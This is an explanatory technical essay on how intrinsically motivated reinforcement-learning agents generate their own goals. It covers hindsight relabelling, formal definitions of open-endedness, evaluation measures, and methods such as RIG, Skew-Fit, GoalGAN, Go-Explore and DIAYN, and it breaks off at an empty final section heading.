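# Open-ended goal generation in intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning agents

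## What does it mean for a learning agent to set its own goals?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In most applications, a human engineer decides beforehand what earns reward, such as winning a game of Go or putting a box on a shelf. In a smaller line of research, the agent forms its own goals, practises them and scores its own success. Researchers call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for self and goal. They hope to build an agent that keeps acquiring skills for as long as it runs, somewhat as a child does at play. So far, though, most of these agents set themselves only one kind of goal, which is to reproduce a state or effect they have already encountered.

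### Reward, and what remains without it

In the standard formalism, the environment is in a state s at each step and the agent picks an action a. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ.

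For example, a robot arm might sit at a table with a puck on it and a small drawer at one side. The state lists the angles and velocities of the joints and the positions of the puck and drawer, and an action is a small displacement of the gripper. An engineer who wants the puck in the far corner can set the reward R to 1 when the puck is there and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to write but hard to learn from, because an untrained arm moving at random almost never receives a 1. Designing more informative rewards takes expertise. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier project on stacking one brick on another whose cost function had five terms, each of which needed careful weighting.

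Without the reward function R, the environment still has dynamics but no longer specifies a task. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) starts from this setting, in which the agent must acquire a repertoire of skills without being told which ones. Since the learning algorithm still requires a numerical reward to maximise, the agent must compute its own. This survey is the source of the framework and much of the vocabulary below.

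### Two families of intrinsic motivation

An intrinsic motivation is a learning signal that the agent computes for itself, with no reward from outside. The term comes from psychology, where it has a narrower meaning than "internal". Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, give the example of a child who works hard at homework because it may one day lead to a dream job. The motivation is internal because it comes from the child, but extrinsic because the work serves a separate outcome. A robot's reward for a full battery is not intrinsic either, since it depends on what one particular sensor reading means. An intrinsic reward depends only on how pieces of information compare with one another, such as how far an observation differs from a prediction.

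Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, classified intrinsic reward signals into families, two of which researchers still use to organise the field. In the first, the knowledge-based family, the agent keeps a predictive model and is rewarded according to how its predictions compare with what happens. In the simplest version, the reward is proportional to the prediction error, r = C · ‖ẽ − e‖, where ẽ is the predicted event, e the actual one and C a constant. A novelty version gives a reward of C · (1 − P(e)), where P(e) is the event's estimated probability, so rarer events give larger rewards. A robot arm with this kind of reward would keep knocking a puck about for as long as the puck's slides remained hard to predict.

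The second family concerns competence. The agent first sets a target configuration, such as the drawer standing 10 cm open. It then acts until a time limit and measures the gap between the target and the result. Its reward depends on that gap, or on how the gap changes over repeated attempts. The agent therefore chooses what to attempt on a slow time scale and which movements to make on a fast one.

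Only competence-based motivation requires an agent to represent a goal. Prediction error is computed after the outcome is observed, and the policy it trains takes only the state as input. The agent therefore has no representation of a future outcome that one could change to make it act differently in the same state. A competence-driven agent needs a goal before it acts, because its policy and the final measurement of its performance both refer to that goal. Oudeyer and Kaplan also stress that being able to predict a situation may have little to do with being able to change it. An agent controlling a robot arm might predict perfectly that a locked drawer will stay shut, yet be unable to open it. Conversely, an agent can learn to reach its goals by trial and error without making explicit predictions.

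In practice the border is unclear. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, sort 24 intrinsic objectives into three families, purely to organise them: curiosity, entropy (which favours rarely visited states) and competency. They class empowerment, a measure of how many distinguishable outcomes an agent's actions can produce, as competency, whereas Oudeyer and Kaplan had listed it with the knowledge-based signals. Some related methods give the policy a random label and reward it for behaving recognisably differently under each label. Colas and colleagues count these as goal-setting agents, although the papers that introduced them rarely mention goals. A workable test is whether the policy receives some representation of what it is to achieve as an input. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) draws the same contrast between curiosity methods,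 which reward prediction error or learning progress, and autotelic methods, which generate and practise goals.

Both families come from developmental robotics, which builds robots partly to model how infants learn, and the knowledge-based one matured first. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) drew on psychology for systems that seek out novel or curious situations. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes the best-known experiment from this work, in which a four-legged robot sat on an infant's play mat with an elephant to bite, a hanging toy to bash and a second robot that imitated its sounds. The robot's reward was the decrease in its own prediction errors. It began with unorganised babbling, then tried out its movements one at a time, and later turned to the toys and the other robot.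 This robot set no goals, but a decade later *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) described a humanoid robot that was given goals to choose from. In the set-up that Oudeyer recounts, the robot could reach a joystick that steered a toy crane, and the crane could push a ball that lay out of the robot's reach. The robot practised whichever targets it was improving on, and within a few hours it progressed from moving its hand to moving the joystick, the crane and finally the ball. Nobody had singled out the ball, although the researchers had defined a separate space of goals for each object in advance. Systems of this generation mostly kept a library of past attempts and their outcomes, while the agents in the survey by Colas and colleagues combine the same idea with deep neural networks. *Playful Agentic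 Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work with a robot system that proposes practice tasks for itself before it receives any instruction.

### A goal as a pair

Psychologists describe a goal as a mental representation of something in the future that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. Colas and colleagues formalize this as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). The embedding z_g is a compact code for the goal, such as a few coordinates, an index in a list, or a numerical encoding of a sentence. The goal-achievement function R_g scores how well a state or a stretch of behaviour satisfies the goal. The commitment corresponds to a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the current state and the embedding as input and returns an action. They define a skill as a goal together with a policy that reaches it.

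Neither half of the pair is enough alone. The code (0.4, 0.1) could be a place for the puck or a place for the gripper, and only the goal-achievement function settles which. Write φ(s) for the features of the state that the goal concerns, here the coordinates of the puck, and ε for a tolerance. Then

R_g(s) = 1 if ‖φ(s) − z_g‖ < ε, and 0 otherwise.

This is a target-state goal, in which chosen features must take given values. The goal "the drawer is open" fits the same pair, but its function is a yes-or-no classifier that many different states can satisfy. Forestier and colleagues let the function score a whole trajectory, which allows goals such as moving as fast as possible while keeping to a certain pattern of leg movement.

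The definition is therefore much broader than common practice. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, observe that goals in most existing benchmarks are still target states or observations. Their typical example is a simulated ant in a maze, where each goal specifies two coordinates for the ant's body. The formal pair is now also used outside robotics, and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) restates it in a more general account of how goals shape what an agent represents.

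An agent that begins with no goals at all may have to learn four things besides its policy:

1. How to represent goals, that is, the embeddings.
2. The support, meaning the part of the goal space from which it can actually draw goals. A puck position inside the tabletop should not be in it.
3. How to choose among the goals in the support.
4. The goal-achievement function.

For the arm, an engineer could supply coordinates as the embedding, the table's surface as the support, and distance as the score. This would leave the agent only the third problem, picking points on the table. It would still count as autotelic, because Colas and colleagues apply the word to any architecture that selects its own goals. They add that only a few architectures tackle all four problems.

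The bar for setting one's own goals is low, and whether a system clears it can depend on where one draws the boundary of the agent. At the start of each training episode, the reinforcement learning system Agent57 selects a parameter that balances external reward against a curiosity bonus. Its designers do not speak of goals, but Colas and colleagues read the parameter as a goal embedding and count the mechanism that selects it as part of the agent, which makes Agent57 autotelic with no change to its code. The same reading would make almost any system autotelic if its training script draws targets at random. So the statement that an agent "sets its own goals" is not very informative unless one knows which of the four parts its designers fixed by hand.

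### One cycle of the loop

Colas and colleagues give a general procedure for autotelic reinforcement learning agents. To illustrate one pass through it, suppose the arm's possible goals include puck positions and drawer openings.

The agent observes the starting state, with the puck in the middle of the table and the drawer shut. It samples a goal, which is to move the puck 40 cm to the right. The policy receives the state and the goal's embedding and acts for a fixed number of steps. The arm, still clumsy, clips the puck, which slides 25 cm and stops. On the follow-through, the gripper catches the drawer handle and pulls the drawer 10 cm open. The agent stores each transition (s, a, s′) in memory. The episode scores zero on the goal the agent was pursuing.

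Hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn from the failure by replacing the goal attached to stored transitions with one that the episode happened to achieve. The same motor commands are a successful example of sliding the puck 25 cm, and also of opening the drawer by 10 cm. The substitution is valid because the goal affected only which actions the arm took. Given those actions, the puck would have travelled 25 cm whatever the goal. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from behaviour other than that of the policy it is training. The agent must also be able to calculate the score of any stored step under the new goal.

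The agent recomputes the rewards using the new labels and updates its policy. A single network serves every goal, so training on a 25 cm target also changes the agent's behaviour when the target is 40 cm. If the design allows it, the agent then revises its embeddings, support, goal-achievement function and rule for choosing goals. It then observes the table again and draws the next goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested how much relabelling helps. In their toy problem, the agent flips one bit at a time to make a row of n bits match a target row, and receives a reward of −1 at every step until it does. A standard algorithm solved this for rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of these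 tasks. Adding a novelty bonus, a knowledge-based motivation, led to some progress on sliding but none on the others. With relabelling, the arm solved all three almost perfectly, though the researchers started half of the training episodes for lifting with the box already in the gripper. The arm came close to solving the sliding task only when the substitute goals were taken from later in the same episode. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise in the observations.

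The arm was still not autotelic, because the researchers had specified the random distribution its targets came from. Relabelling helps an agent learn about goals regardless of who supplies them. Matthews and colleagues trace it to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993 that updated every goal from every step, and describe the 2017 version as ubiquitous where the reward only marks success or failure. Relabelling takes more computation as the number of substitute goals grows, so most systems use one or a handful per step. Matthews and colleagues instead use a network that outputs values for all goals at once. With 512 goals, it ran only 34% slower than learning about a single goal, while naive relabelling with all 512 was 264 times slower than their method.

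Relabelling in this form also needs a way to identify a goal that a given state satisfies. This is trivial for the puck, because the goal is the puck's position. The substitute goals are always outcomes the agent has already reached. Generalisation can extend the agent's abilities a little beyond these outcomes, so a network trained on examples of the puck stopping at 25 cm and 45 cm may well manage 40 cm. But if the arm has never touched the drawer handle, its memory will contain no example of an open drawer, however many pucks it has slid.

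## What would count as open-ended or creative goal generation?

A robot arm that only slides pucks can set itself a new target every day by picking a spot a few millimetres from the earlier ones. Whether this counts as open-ended depends on the definition, and researchers long used the term without defining it. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) report that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term in 2022, and that they found very few attempts to define it. Under their own definition, and under one that a Google DeepMind group published the following year, an outside observer judges what is new.

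### Two definitions

Sigaud and colleagues begin with a process, which is anything that generates tokens over time. The tokens might be policies, observations or goals. An observer considers the process open-ended if

for every time t, there is a later time t′ at which it generates a token that is new to this observer.

A goal-conditioned learning problem is open-ended if its goals come from such a process. Because another new token will always appear, the number of goals eventually exceeds any N, so a finite list of goals can never qualify. The definition is deliberately minimal. It allows goals to come from the agent, a teacher or the environment, and it doesn't require the agent to get better at reaching them. Sigaud and colleagues consider this last omission the main limitation of their work.

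Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the observer more to do. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could again be goals. After seeing the first t of them, the observer uses a statistical model to predict a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for this observer if it is both novel and learnable:

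Novel: ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: ∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning at time t will always later meet something harder to predict than what came before. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence makes any later item easier to predict. The measure of prediction error determines what counts as interesting, because it sets which features of an artifact the observer tries to predict. The observer has to choose this measure in advance, without knowledge of the system.

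### Noise, numbers and games

A screen of random dots is the standard problem case. Practically every frame is new to an observer who compares frames dot by dot, so the screen could count as open-ended indefinitely under the definition of Sigaud and colleagues. However, it fails the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues. Every frame comes from the same distribution, so for an observer who stops learning at time t, all later frames are equally hard to predict on average. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

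Sigaud and colleagues imagine one agent whose goals are to count to 1, to 2, to 3 and so on, and another that aims for speeds ever closer to its top speed. They call both cases simplistic, though both satisfy their definition for a naive observer. Under the formulas of Hughes and colleagues, whether counting is open-ended depends on the observer's model. An observer who has learned the rule "add one" predicts every later number exactly, so nothing is novel. A cruder observer, who always predicts the last number seen, makes an error of T − t. That error grows with T, which satisfies the novelty condition, and shrinks as t increases, which satisfies learnability, so counting is open-ended for this observer. The learnability condition excludes noise, but trivial sequences are excluded only if the observer is competent enough to predict them.

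Suppose the arm invents games. It slides the puck into a corner, then bounces it off the front of the drawer, then tries to shut the drawer before the puck arrives. If the games build on one another, someone who has watched nine of them will follow the tenth more easily than someone who left after the third. Both formulas describe this pattern. If all the games are variations on one template, the observer learns the template and the games stop being novel. If their rules are arbitrary, they resemble the switching television.

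Under a strict reading of the formulas, even a very good inventor would not count as open-ended. A single game that does not help to predict some later game violates the learnability condition, and a run of equally surprising games violates the novelty condition, because the surprise has to keep rising. Hughes and colleagues concede that their learnability condition is rather strict, and suggest a weaker version in which the error may fail to fall with some small probability δ. They also allow for a finite time horizon, because an observer can only watch for a limited time. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on tasks from a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it finitely open-ended, with a horizon of one month.

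### More goals, or new kinds of goal

Sigaud and colleagues offer two ways to exclude the trivial cases. The first is to use a more demanding observer. If the observer ignores differences of less than 5 cm, a table one metre square holds only a few hundred distinct puck positions, so the arm will run out of new ones. The second is to consider where the goals come from. In what they call a first-order problem, every goal comes from the same goal space. In a second-order problem, one open-ended process generates new goal spaces and another generates goals within each. An arm that moved from puck positions to drawer openings, and then to rhythms it could tap on the table, would be closer to the second-order case. They acknowledge that even this can be trivial. An agent could create a "new" space by adding the position of a second puck, then a third, and so on.

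Artificial-life researchers, who try to recreate features of living systems in software and hardware, reached a similar distinction earlier. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Tim Taylor's 2002 argument that most evolving systems produced only "more-of-the-same" innovations. The paper connects the distinction with three kinds of creativity described by the creativity theorist Margaret Boden. Exploratory creativity finds new instances within an existing space, such as another spot for the puck. Combinational creativity joins familiar elements, such as the puck and the open drawer. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, making possible ideas that nobody could have formed before. For the arm, whose earlier goals could refer only to positions, this might mean coming to represent how quietly it moves.

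Creativity and open-endedness are different properties. Soros and colleagues report that the usual definition of creativity requires a result to be both novel and valuable, and that some theorists add surprise. The counting agent goes on forever but creates nothing of value, while an agent that invented one excellent game and then stopped would be creative by most accounts but not open-ended. Boden also distinguishes what is new to an individual from what is new in history. When the arm first pulls open the drawer, the event is new only to the arm. This is evidence that the agent can go beyond its own experience, but not that it can discover anything new to people.

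### What the usual measures detect

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the experimenter knows the task and can count successes. An agent that chooses its own goals may become good at things nobody planned to test. Colas and colleagues therefore list several proxies for evaluating such agents, each of which is a partial measure.

The simplest measure is state coverage, such as the share of a maze that the agent has visited. It can identify an agent that never leaves its corner. But a curiosity-driven agent with no goals can also score well, as can a robot arm that has pushed a puck all over the table but never tried the drawer. Experimenters may instead list interesting interactions, such as grasping an object or putting one inside another, and count how many occur. This count captures new kinds of behaviour, but misses any that the experimenter did not foresee, such as a new game.

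Success on held-out goals, which the experimenter excludes from training and sets at the end, shows whether the policy generalises. Because the experimenter supplies these goals, an agent could reach all of them without being able to propose any.

Transfer tests measure whether free practice improves performance on later tasks. Sigaud and colleagues describe a protocol by Cartoni and Baldassarre in which the agent first spends a very long period without external rewards or goals, then faces tasks drawn at random from the same environment. The protocol can compare agents that have practised entirely different things. Sigaud and colleagues admit that it does not evaluate open-endedness itself. An agent might stop inventing goals halfway through the first period and still have learned enough to do well.

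Only human judges can give credit for a game that nobody anticipated. Colas and colleagues would like people to interact directly with the trained agent, set it goals and look for what it does well. They accept that this is a poor way to compare methods scientifically, which requires more objective measures.

The measure closest to the definitions is the rate at which new goals appear. Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting the number of distinct goals an agent has discovered or mastered, and extrapolating the curve. A curve that flattens towards a constant is evidence against open-endedness, while one that keeps rising, even logarithmically, is evidence for it. But the counting agent produces a straight line, so the plot is informative only if the rule for what makes a goal new is sound. A curve may also rise throughout an experiment and flatten later. AdA's, for example, would not have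 seemed to flatten in its first weeks. Inspecting the goal generator itself helps, because it can show whether the agent proposes goals outside the distribution of its experience, regardless of how well its policy pursues them.

### Is "interesting" only a matter of taste?

All this leaves a good deal to the observer. Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros argued in a 2016 workshop paper, summarised by Colas and colleagues, that subjectivity has a proper role in evaluating open-ended systems because open-endedness and interestingness are so closely linked. This was a reply to the possible objection that a property which depends on the observer is no basis for science. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) gives the example of a bicycle with gears, which is an impressive innovation only in a world with hills, and only to people who want to climb them.

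In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics", intended to measure open-endedness in simulated evolution objectively. Geb, a virtual world of evolving creatures, passed at the highest level, although observers could see little of note beyond creatures learning to chase one another. Lehman and Stanley (2012), in *Beyond Open-Endedness*, tried to quantify impressiveness as a property in its own right. A similar problem to Geb's arose in 2019, when Arend Hintze presented a simple evolving system as meeting every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution and concluded that the field should concentrate on complexity and diversity instead. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, welcomed better definitions of those two terms but argued that open-endedness was still worth studying for its own sake.

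Hughes and colleagues answer the objection differently. Once the observer is fixed, they can measure open-endedness by how well that observer predicts the system. The observer can be a person, a language model acting as judge, or a predictor trained on the artifacts as they arrive. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but someone still has to judge which observer to use. An oracle that knew perfect play in Go would find nothing novel in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, while an average player would eventually stop learning from it. A claim that an agent generates goals open-endedly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the observer, the period, and whether the goals come from one space or several.

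### Sampling and curiosity

The definitions so far judge what a system produces. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, look at how it works. Their target is the habit of calling language-model agents curious because they try many options. While such an agent is running, the weights of its language model normally stay fixed. More random word choice, picking the best of many answers, searching a tree of possibilities and retrieving documents all change how one samples the model or what text it receives. None of them updates a model of the environment. Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet four commitments, with a fifth for open-ended settings:

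1. The agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much it expects to learn from them.
4. The improvement outlasts the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

Voyager, a language-model agent that builds a library of programs as skills, falls short of the criteria because no part of it scores predictions about the environment. WorldLLM does better because it keeps a set of plain-language hypotheses, revises them after each round of observations and seeks out situations that they predict badly. Amayuelas and colleagues credit it with the first four commitments, although its weights never change. The criteria are thus more lenient than the paper's slogan about fixed distributions,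 since an agent could satisfy them by revising written hypotheses alone.

They also consider the objection that a language model already learns within its context, since its predictions improve as observations accumulate. They grant that this can satisfy the first two commitments. But in-context learning does not by itself make the agent choose informative actions, and the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context.

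It is unclear how much this bears on goals. Independent samples from a fixed distribution fail the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues for the same reason random dots do. But an agent that feeds its own history back into the model is no longer sampling independently, and people might keep finding its games surprising and instructive even if it never tried to improve a prediction. The robot on the play mat, which sought situations where its prediction errors were falling, seems to meet the first four commitments even though it set no goals.

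Only the fifth commitment concerns where goals come from, and it is the least developed. Amayuelas and colleagues propose behavioural tests for the other four but not for this one. For the second, prediction errors must fall further than in a control agent that did not receive the observations. For the fourth, the agent must stay accurate when its context is erased, but not when its stored memory is erased too. They judge that AutoDiscovery, a system that picks its own hypotheses to test on real data, comes closest to meeting the fifth, but fault it because people supply the datasets. Yet every agent starts in an environment it did not choose, and the commitment does not specify how much of the frame an agent must create itself.

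## Why do most agents choose states they have already reached?

An agent that invents a goal cannot tell in advance whether the goal is possible in its world. A state it has already visited is known to be possible, and it also provides nearly everything else that training needs. Most systems in the survey by Colas and colleagues draw their goals from visited states, from a model fitted to visited states, or from a range of states that an engineer has specified. The agent can gain many new goals this way, but each one is still a state to reach.

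### What a visited state supplies

Suppose the arm has just slid the puck to a new spot. The puck's coordinates there, φ(s), can serve as the embedding z_g of a new goal, and the distance between the puck and z_g determines the reward. Besides a sparse, all-or-nothing reward, Colas and colleagues describe a dense one, −α · D(φ(s), z_g), where D is a distance and α a positive constant, which rises steadily as the puck approaches the goal. The movement that brought the puck to the spot is already a successful example, which hindsight relabelling turns into training data. The same method works for every state, so nobody has to design a new reward when the goal changes. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes goal-conditioned learning as relieving people of this work, since any state used as a goal completely specifies a task.

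The designer has to specify little. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017), for example, the state of a simulated four-legged "ant" has 41 numbers, but a function keeps only the two coordinates of its centre of mass. The ant succeeds, and the episode ends, when it comes within 0.5 units of the target. The total reward is therefore 1 or 0, and the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal, which makes any two goals easy to compare.

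If the goal were instead to tap a steady rhythm, someone would have to write or train a function that scores a whole sequence of movements, and the agent would have no successful example until it produced a rhythm by accident.

Visited states are also known to be valid goals. In *Skew-Fit*, Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that sees through a camera. Ideally it would practise on all possible views of its surroundings equally, but it does not know what they are, and random pixel values are very unlikely to form one. It can be sure only of the views its camera has recorded.

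### Goals made from camera images

A camera gives the robot an image rather than the puck's position. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* that similar arrangements of objects can produce very different pixels, which makes comparing images pixel by pixel unreliable. Their system, RIG, first moves a robot arm at random and records images. It uses them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. RIG then fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the codes. To set a goal, the agent draws a code z_g from this distribution. Its reward is −‖e(s) − z_g‖, where e(s) is the code of the current image.

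The dense reward also lets RIG relabel experience with goals that the episode did not reach. Andrychowicz and colleagues substituted only goals achieved in the same episode, because with a sparse reward almost any other goal would give no reward. RIG takes half of its substitute goals from later in the episode and draws the other half from the Gaussian. In simulated pushing, this mixture worked better than either source alone.

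On a physical robot, using only camera images, RIG learned to reach for targets in about an hour. Over 15 trials, it pushed a puck to an average of 4.5 cm from the target, compared with 14.9 cm for the earlier relabelling method. Another advantage of images over lists of coordinates is that their size does not depend on how many objects they show. An agent trained in simulation with two pucks could handle zero, one or two without any change to its input format.

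Nair and colleagues call the drawn codes imagined goals. A code need not match any one recorded image, but the distribution comes from recorded images, so a typical draw decodes into a scene much like those already recorded. Other draws can be physically implausible or out of reach, which *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) attributes to RIG's assumption that every encoded state is reachable from any starting state.

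RIG's designers chose the distance used to judge success, but an agent can also learn it. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* with a system called DISCERN. After each episode, a second network receives the final image and has to identify the goal image in a set that includes decoys. Training this network moves the final state closer to the goal, and further from the decoys, in a learned embedding. The agent's reward is the similarity between the final state and the goal in that embedding, or zero if the similarity is negative. Objects the agent cannot control don't help identify the goal, so the learned measure comes to reflect what the agent can control. Although DISCERN learns how to judge success, its goals are still past observations, drawn at random from a fixed-size memory.

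### Three sources of goals

The support, meaning the set of goals an agent can draw from, usually comes from an engineer, from memory or from a generative model.

If an engineer declares every point on the tabletop a valid goal, the arm may well get a target that the puck has never reached. The goals are then limited by what the engineer foresaw, not by what the agent has experienced. This method works poorly when the agent cannot reach most of the declared space. Florensa and colleagues let a point move only within a narrow strip of a larger space. With two dimensions, the strip filled a fifth of the space. Its share shrank with each dimension they added, so an agent that drew goals uniformly from the whole space spent more of its practice on goals it could never reach.

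Choosing goals from a memory of past observations avoids most impossible goals, because the agent has already reached the states in it. DISCERN's memory keeps replacing old observations with recent ones, so as the policy improves and reaches new places, those places become available as goals. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) introduced Go-Explore, which makes fuller use of remembered states. It groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive of every cell it has visited, with the best route found so far to each. It repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it, explores from there and adds any new cells to the archive. Ecoffet and colleagues designed it to fix two faults in earlier methods, which tended to lose track of promising places or to wander off course on the way back because they explored while returning.

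Go-Explore's results help explain why returning to known states became so common. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, it averaged 43,791 points, compared with a previous best of 11,618. Its cells in that experiment were shrunken greyscale copies of the screen. In another test, a simulated arm had to put an object on a chosen shelf, in some cases behind a latched door. The final policies succeeded in 99% of trials, while an agent with a novelty bonus based on the same cells had earned no reward after a billion frames. However, the designers chose the cells for the arm experiment by hand, to record details such as the gripper's position and whether it was grasping the object. The original Go-Explore returns to a state by restoring a saved copy of it in the simulator, so its policy never receives a goal. Only a later version, which uses a goal-conditioned policy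 to return, clearly pursues goals.

Remembered goals become unreliable when the environment changes. *Learning with AMIGo* (2020) notes that when environments are newly generated for each episode, an earlier goal may be unfeasible or make no sense. For example, a spot that was open floor in one episode may be inside a wall in the next.

A generative model produces new goals that resemble its training examples. Florensa and colleagues' system, GoalGAN, first runs an untrained policy and fits a generator network to the places it visits. Later it trains the generator on goals that the agent reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. The agent has therefore reached each of these goals at least once, but the generator also produces new goals near them. Florensa and colleagues assume that a policy that can reach one area will sometimes reach neighbouring ones, and in their experiments this was enough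 for the agent to steadily expand the area it could reach. In a maze with several branching paths, where every goal was a position, the average success rate over all reachable goals rose from 1.4% in the first round to 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth.

### Giving rare states more weight

A model fitted to past states also reproduces how often they occurred. An untrained arm leaves the puck near its starting place most of the time, so most of its goals will put the puck there too, and practising them produces more similar states. Pong and colleagues observed this collapse in the goals that RIG generated, where the puck was often in its starting position and the door was always closed.

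Their remedy, Skew-Fit, gives rare states more weight before it fits the next model. If q(s) is the current model's estimate of how common a state is, each recorded state receives the weight

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α < 0.

The algorithm resamples the recorded states in proportion to these weights and trains the new goal generator on the result. Suppose that α = −0.5, that the estimates are exact, and that the puck has ended 100 episodes in the following regions:

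| Region of the table | Visits | Weight per visit | Visits × weight | Share of new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | 90 | 0.9^−0.5 ≈ 1.05 | 94.9 | 75% |
| Middle | 10 | 0.1^−0.5 ≈ 3.16 | 31.6 | 25% |
| Far corner | 0 | none | 0 | 0% |

The middle of the table accounts for a tenth of the experience but a quarter of the goals. With α = −1, the two visited regions would each get half. The far corner gets no goals under any exponent, because there is no recorded state there to weight. If a single episode ends there by luck, making the counts 90, 9 and 1, the shares with the original exponent become about 70%, 22% and 7%. Reweighting therefore makes the agent choose rarely visited states more often, but it needs some other way to reach new states in the first place.

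Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this step leads to a uniform distribution over all valid states, even if the agent does not initially know which states are valid. One condition is that the policy has some chance of ending up in every valid state. Occasional random actions can ensure this, provided that every state is reachable from every other. In practice, the generator may also help by producing goals somewhat beyond the recorded states. This must have happened in a toy world of four rooms, where the simulated policy reached its goals almost exactly, with too little noise to enter another room by accident. Skew-Fit still covered all four rooms by setting goals progressively farther away, while sampling past states without reweighting mostly produced goals near the start.

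The difference also appeared on a real robot that faced a door and received no task reward. With RIG alone, the robot began to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half.

### Skills that differ in where they lead

Some methods begin with no target at all. In DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*, the agent draws an arbitrary label z at the start of each episode and its policy receives the label as an input. A second network, the discriminator, tries to infer the label from the states the agent visits. For each state, the agent receives the reward

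r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. With ten equally likely labels, a state that identifies the label with certainty earns log 10, or about 2.3. A state that reveals nothing about the label earns 0.

This reward raises the mutual information between states and labels, I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the state and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Eysenbach and colleagues relate the method to empowerment, treating each skill as a single action of a higher-level agent. They fix the label probabilities p(z) so that all labels stay equally likely. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned these probabilities and, in their comparison, soon sampled only a handful of skills.

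The labels mean nothing at first, but each comes to stand for a set of states. In small grid worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills. In simulated bodies, the skills included running forwards and backwards, hopping and flipping. Learning these skills resembles goal-reaching because both can be derived from the same quantity. Pong and colleagues derive Skew-Fit from it, with goals G in place of labels: I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S). Varied goals increase H(G), and reaching them reliably reduces H(G | S).

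But states can be easy to tell apart even when they are close together. If the discriminator is accurate, ten skills that leave the puck in places a centimetre apart earn as much reward as ten that spread it over the whole table. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) makes the same criticism with two sets of skills that have equal mutual information, although one explores much better. To counter this problem, Eysenbach and colleagues reward each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which pushes the skills apart. In one of their tests, agents that started in a narrow hallway learned to leave it for a large room, where their skills were easier to distinguish.

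A more basic difficulty is that a new state has not yet been associated with any label. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) calculates the reward in a small grid world, assuming perfect estimates, and finds that it is highest in known states where the skills are easiest to tell apart and zero in novel states. An arm that opened the drawer for the first time would therefore earn less than if it slid the puck as it had before. *COLLIE* (2026) reports that maximising mutual information can lead to static behaviour, and lists later methods that also reward long distances, rare transitions or states that take many steps to reach. These extra rewards encourage the agent to seek new states.

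### Are goals really confined to past experience?

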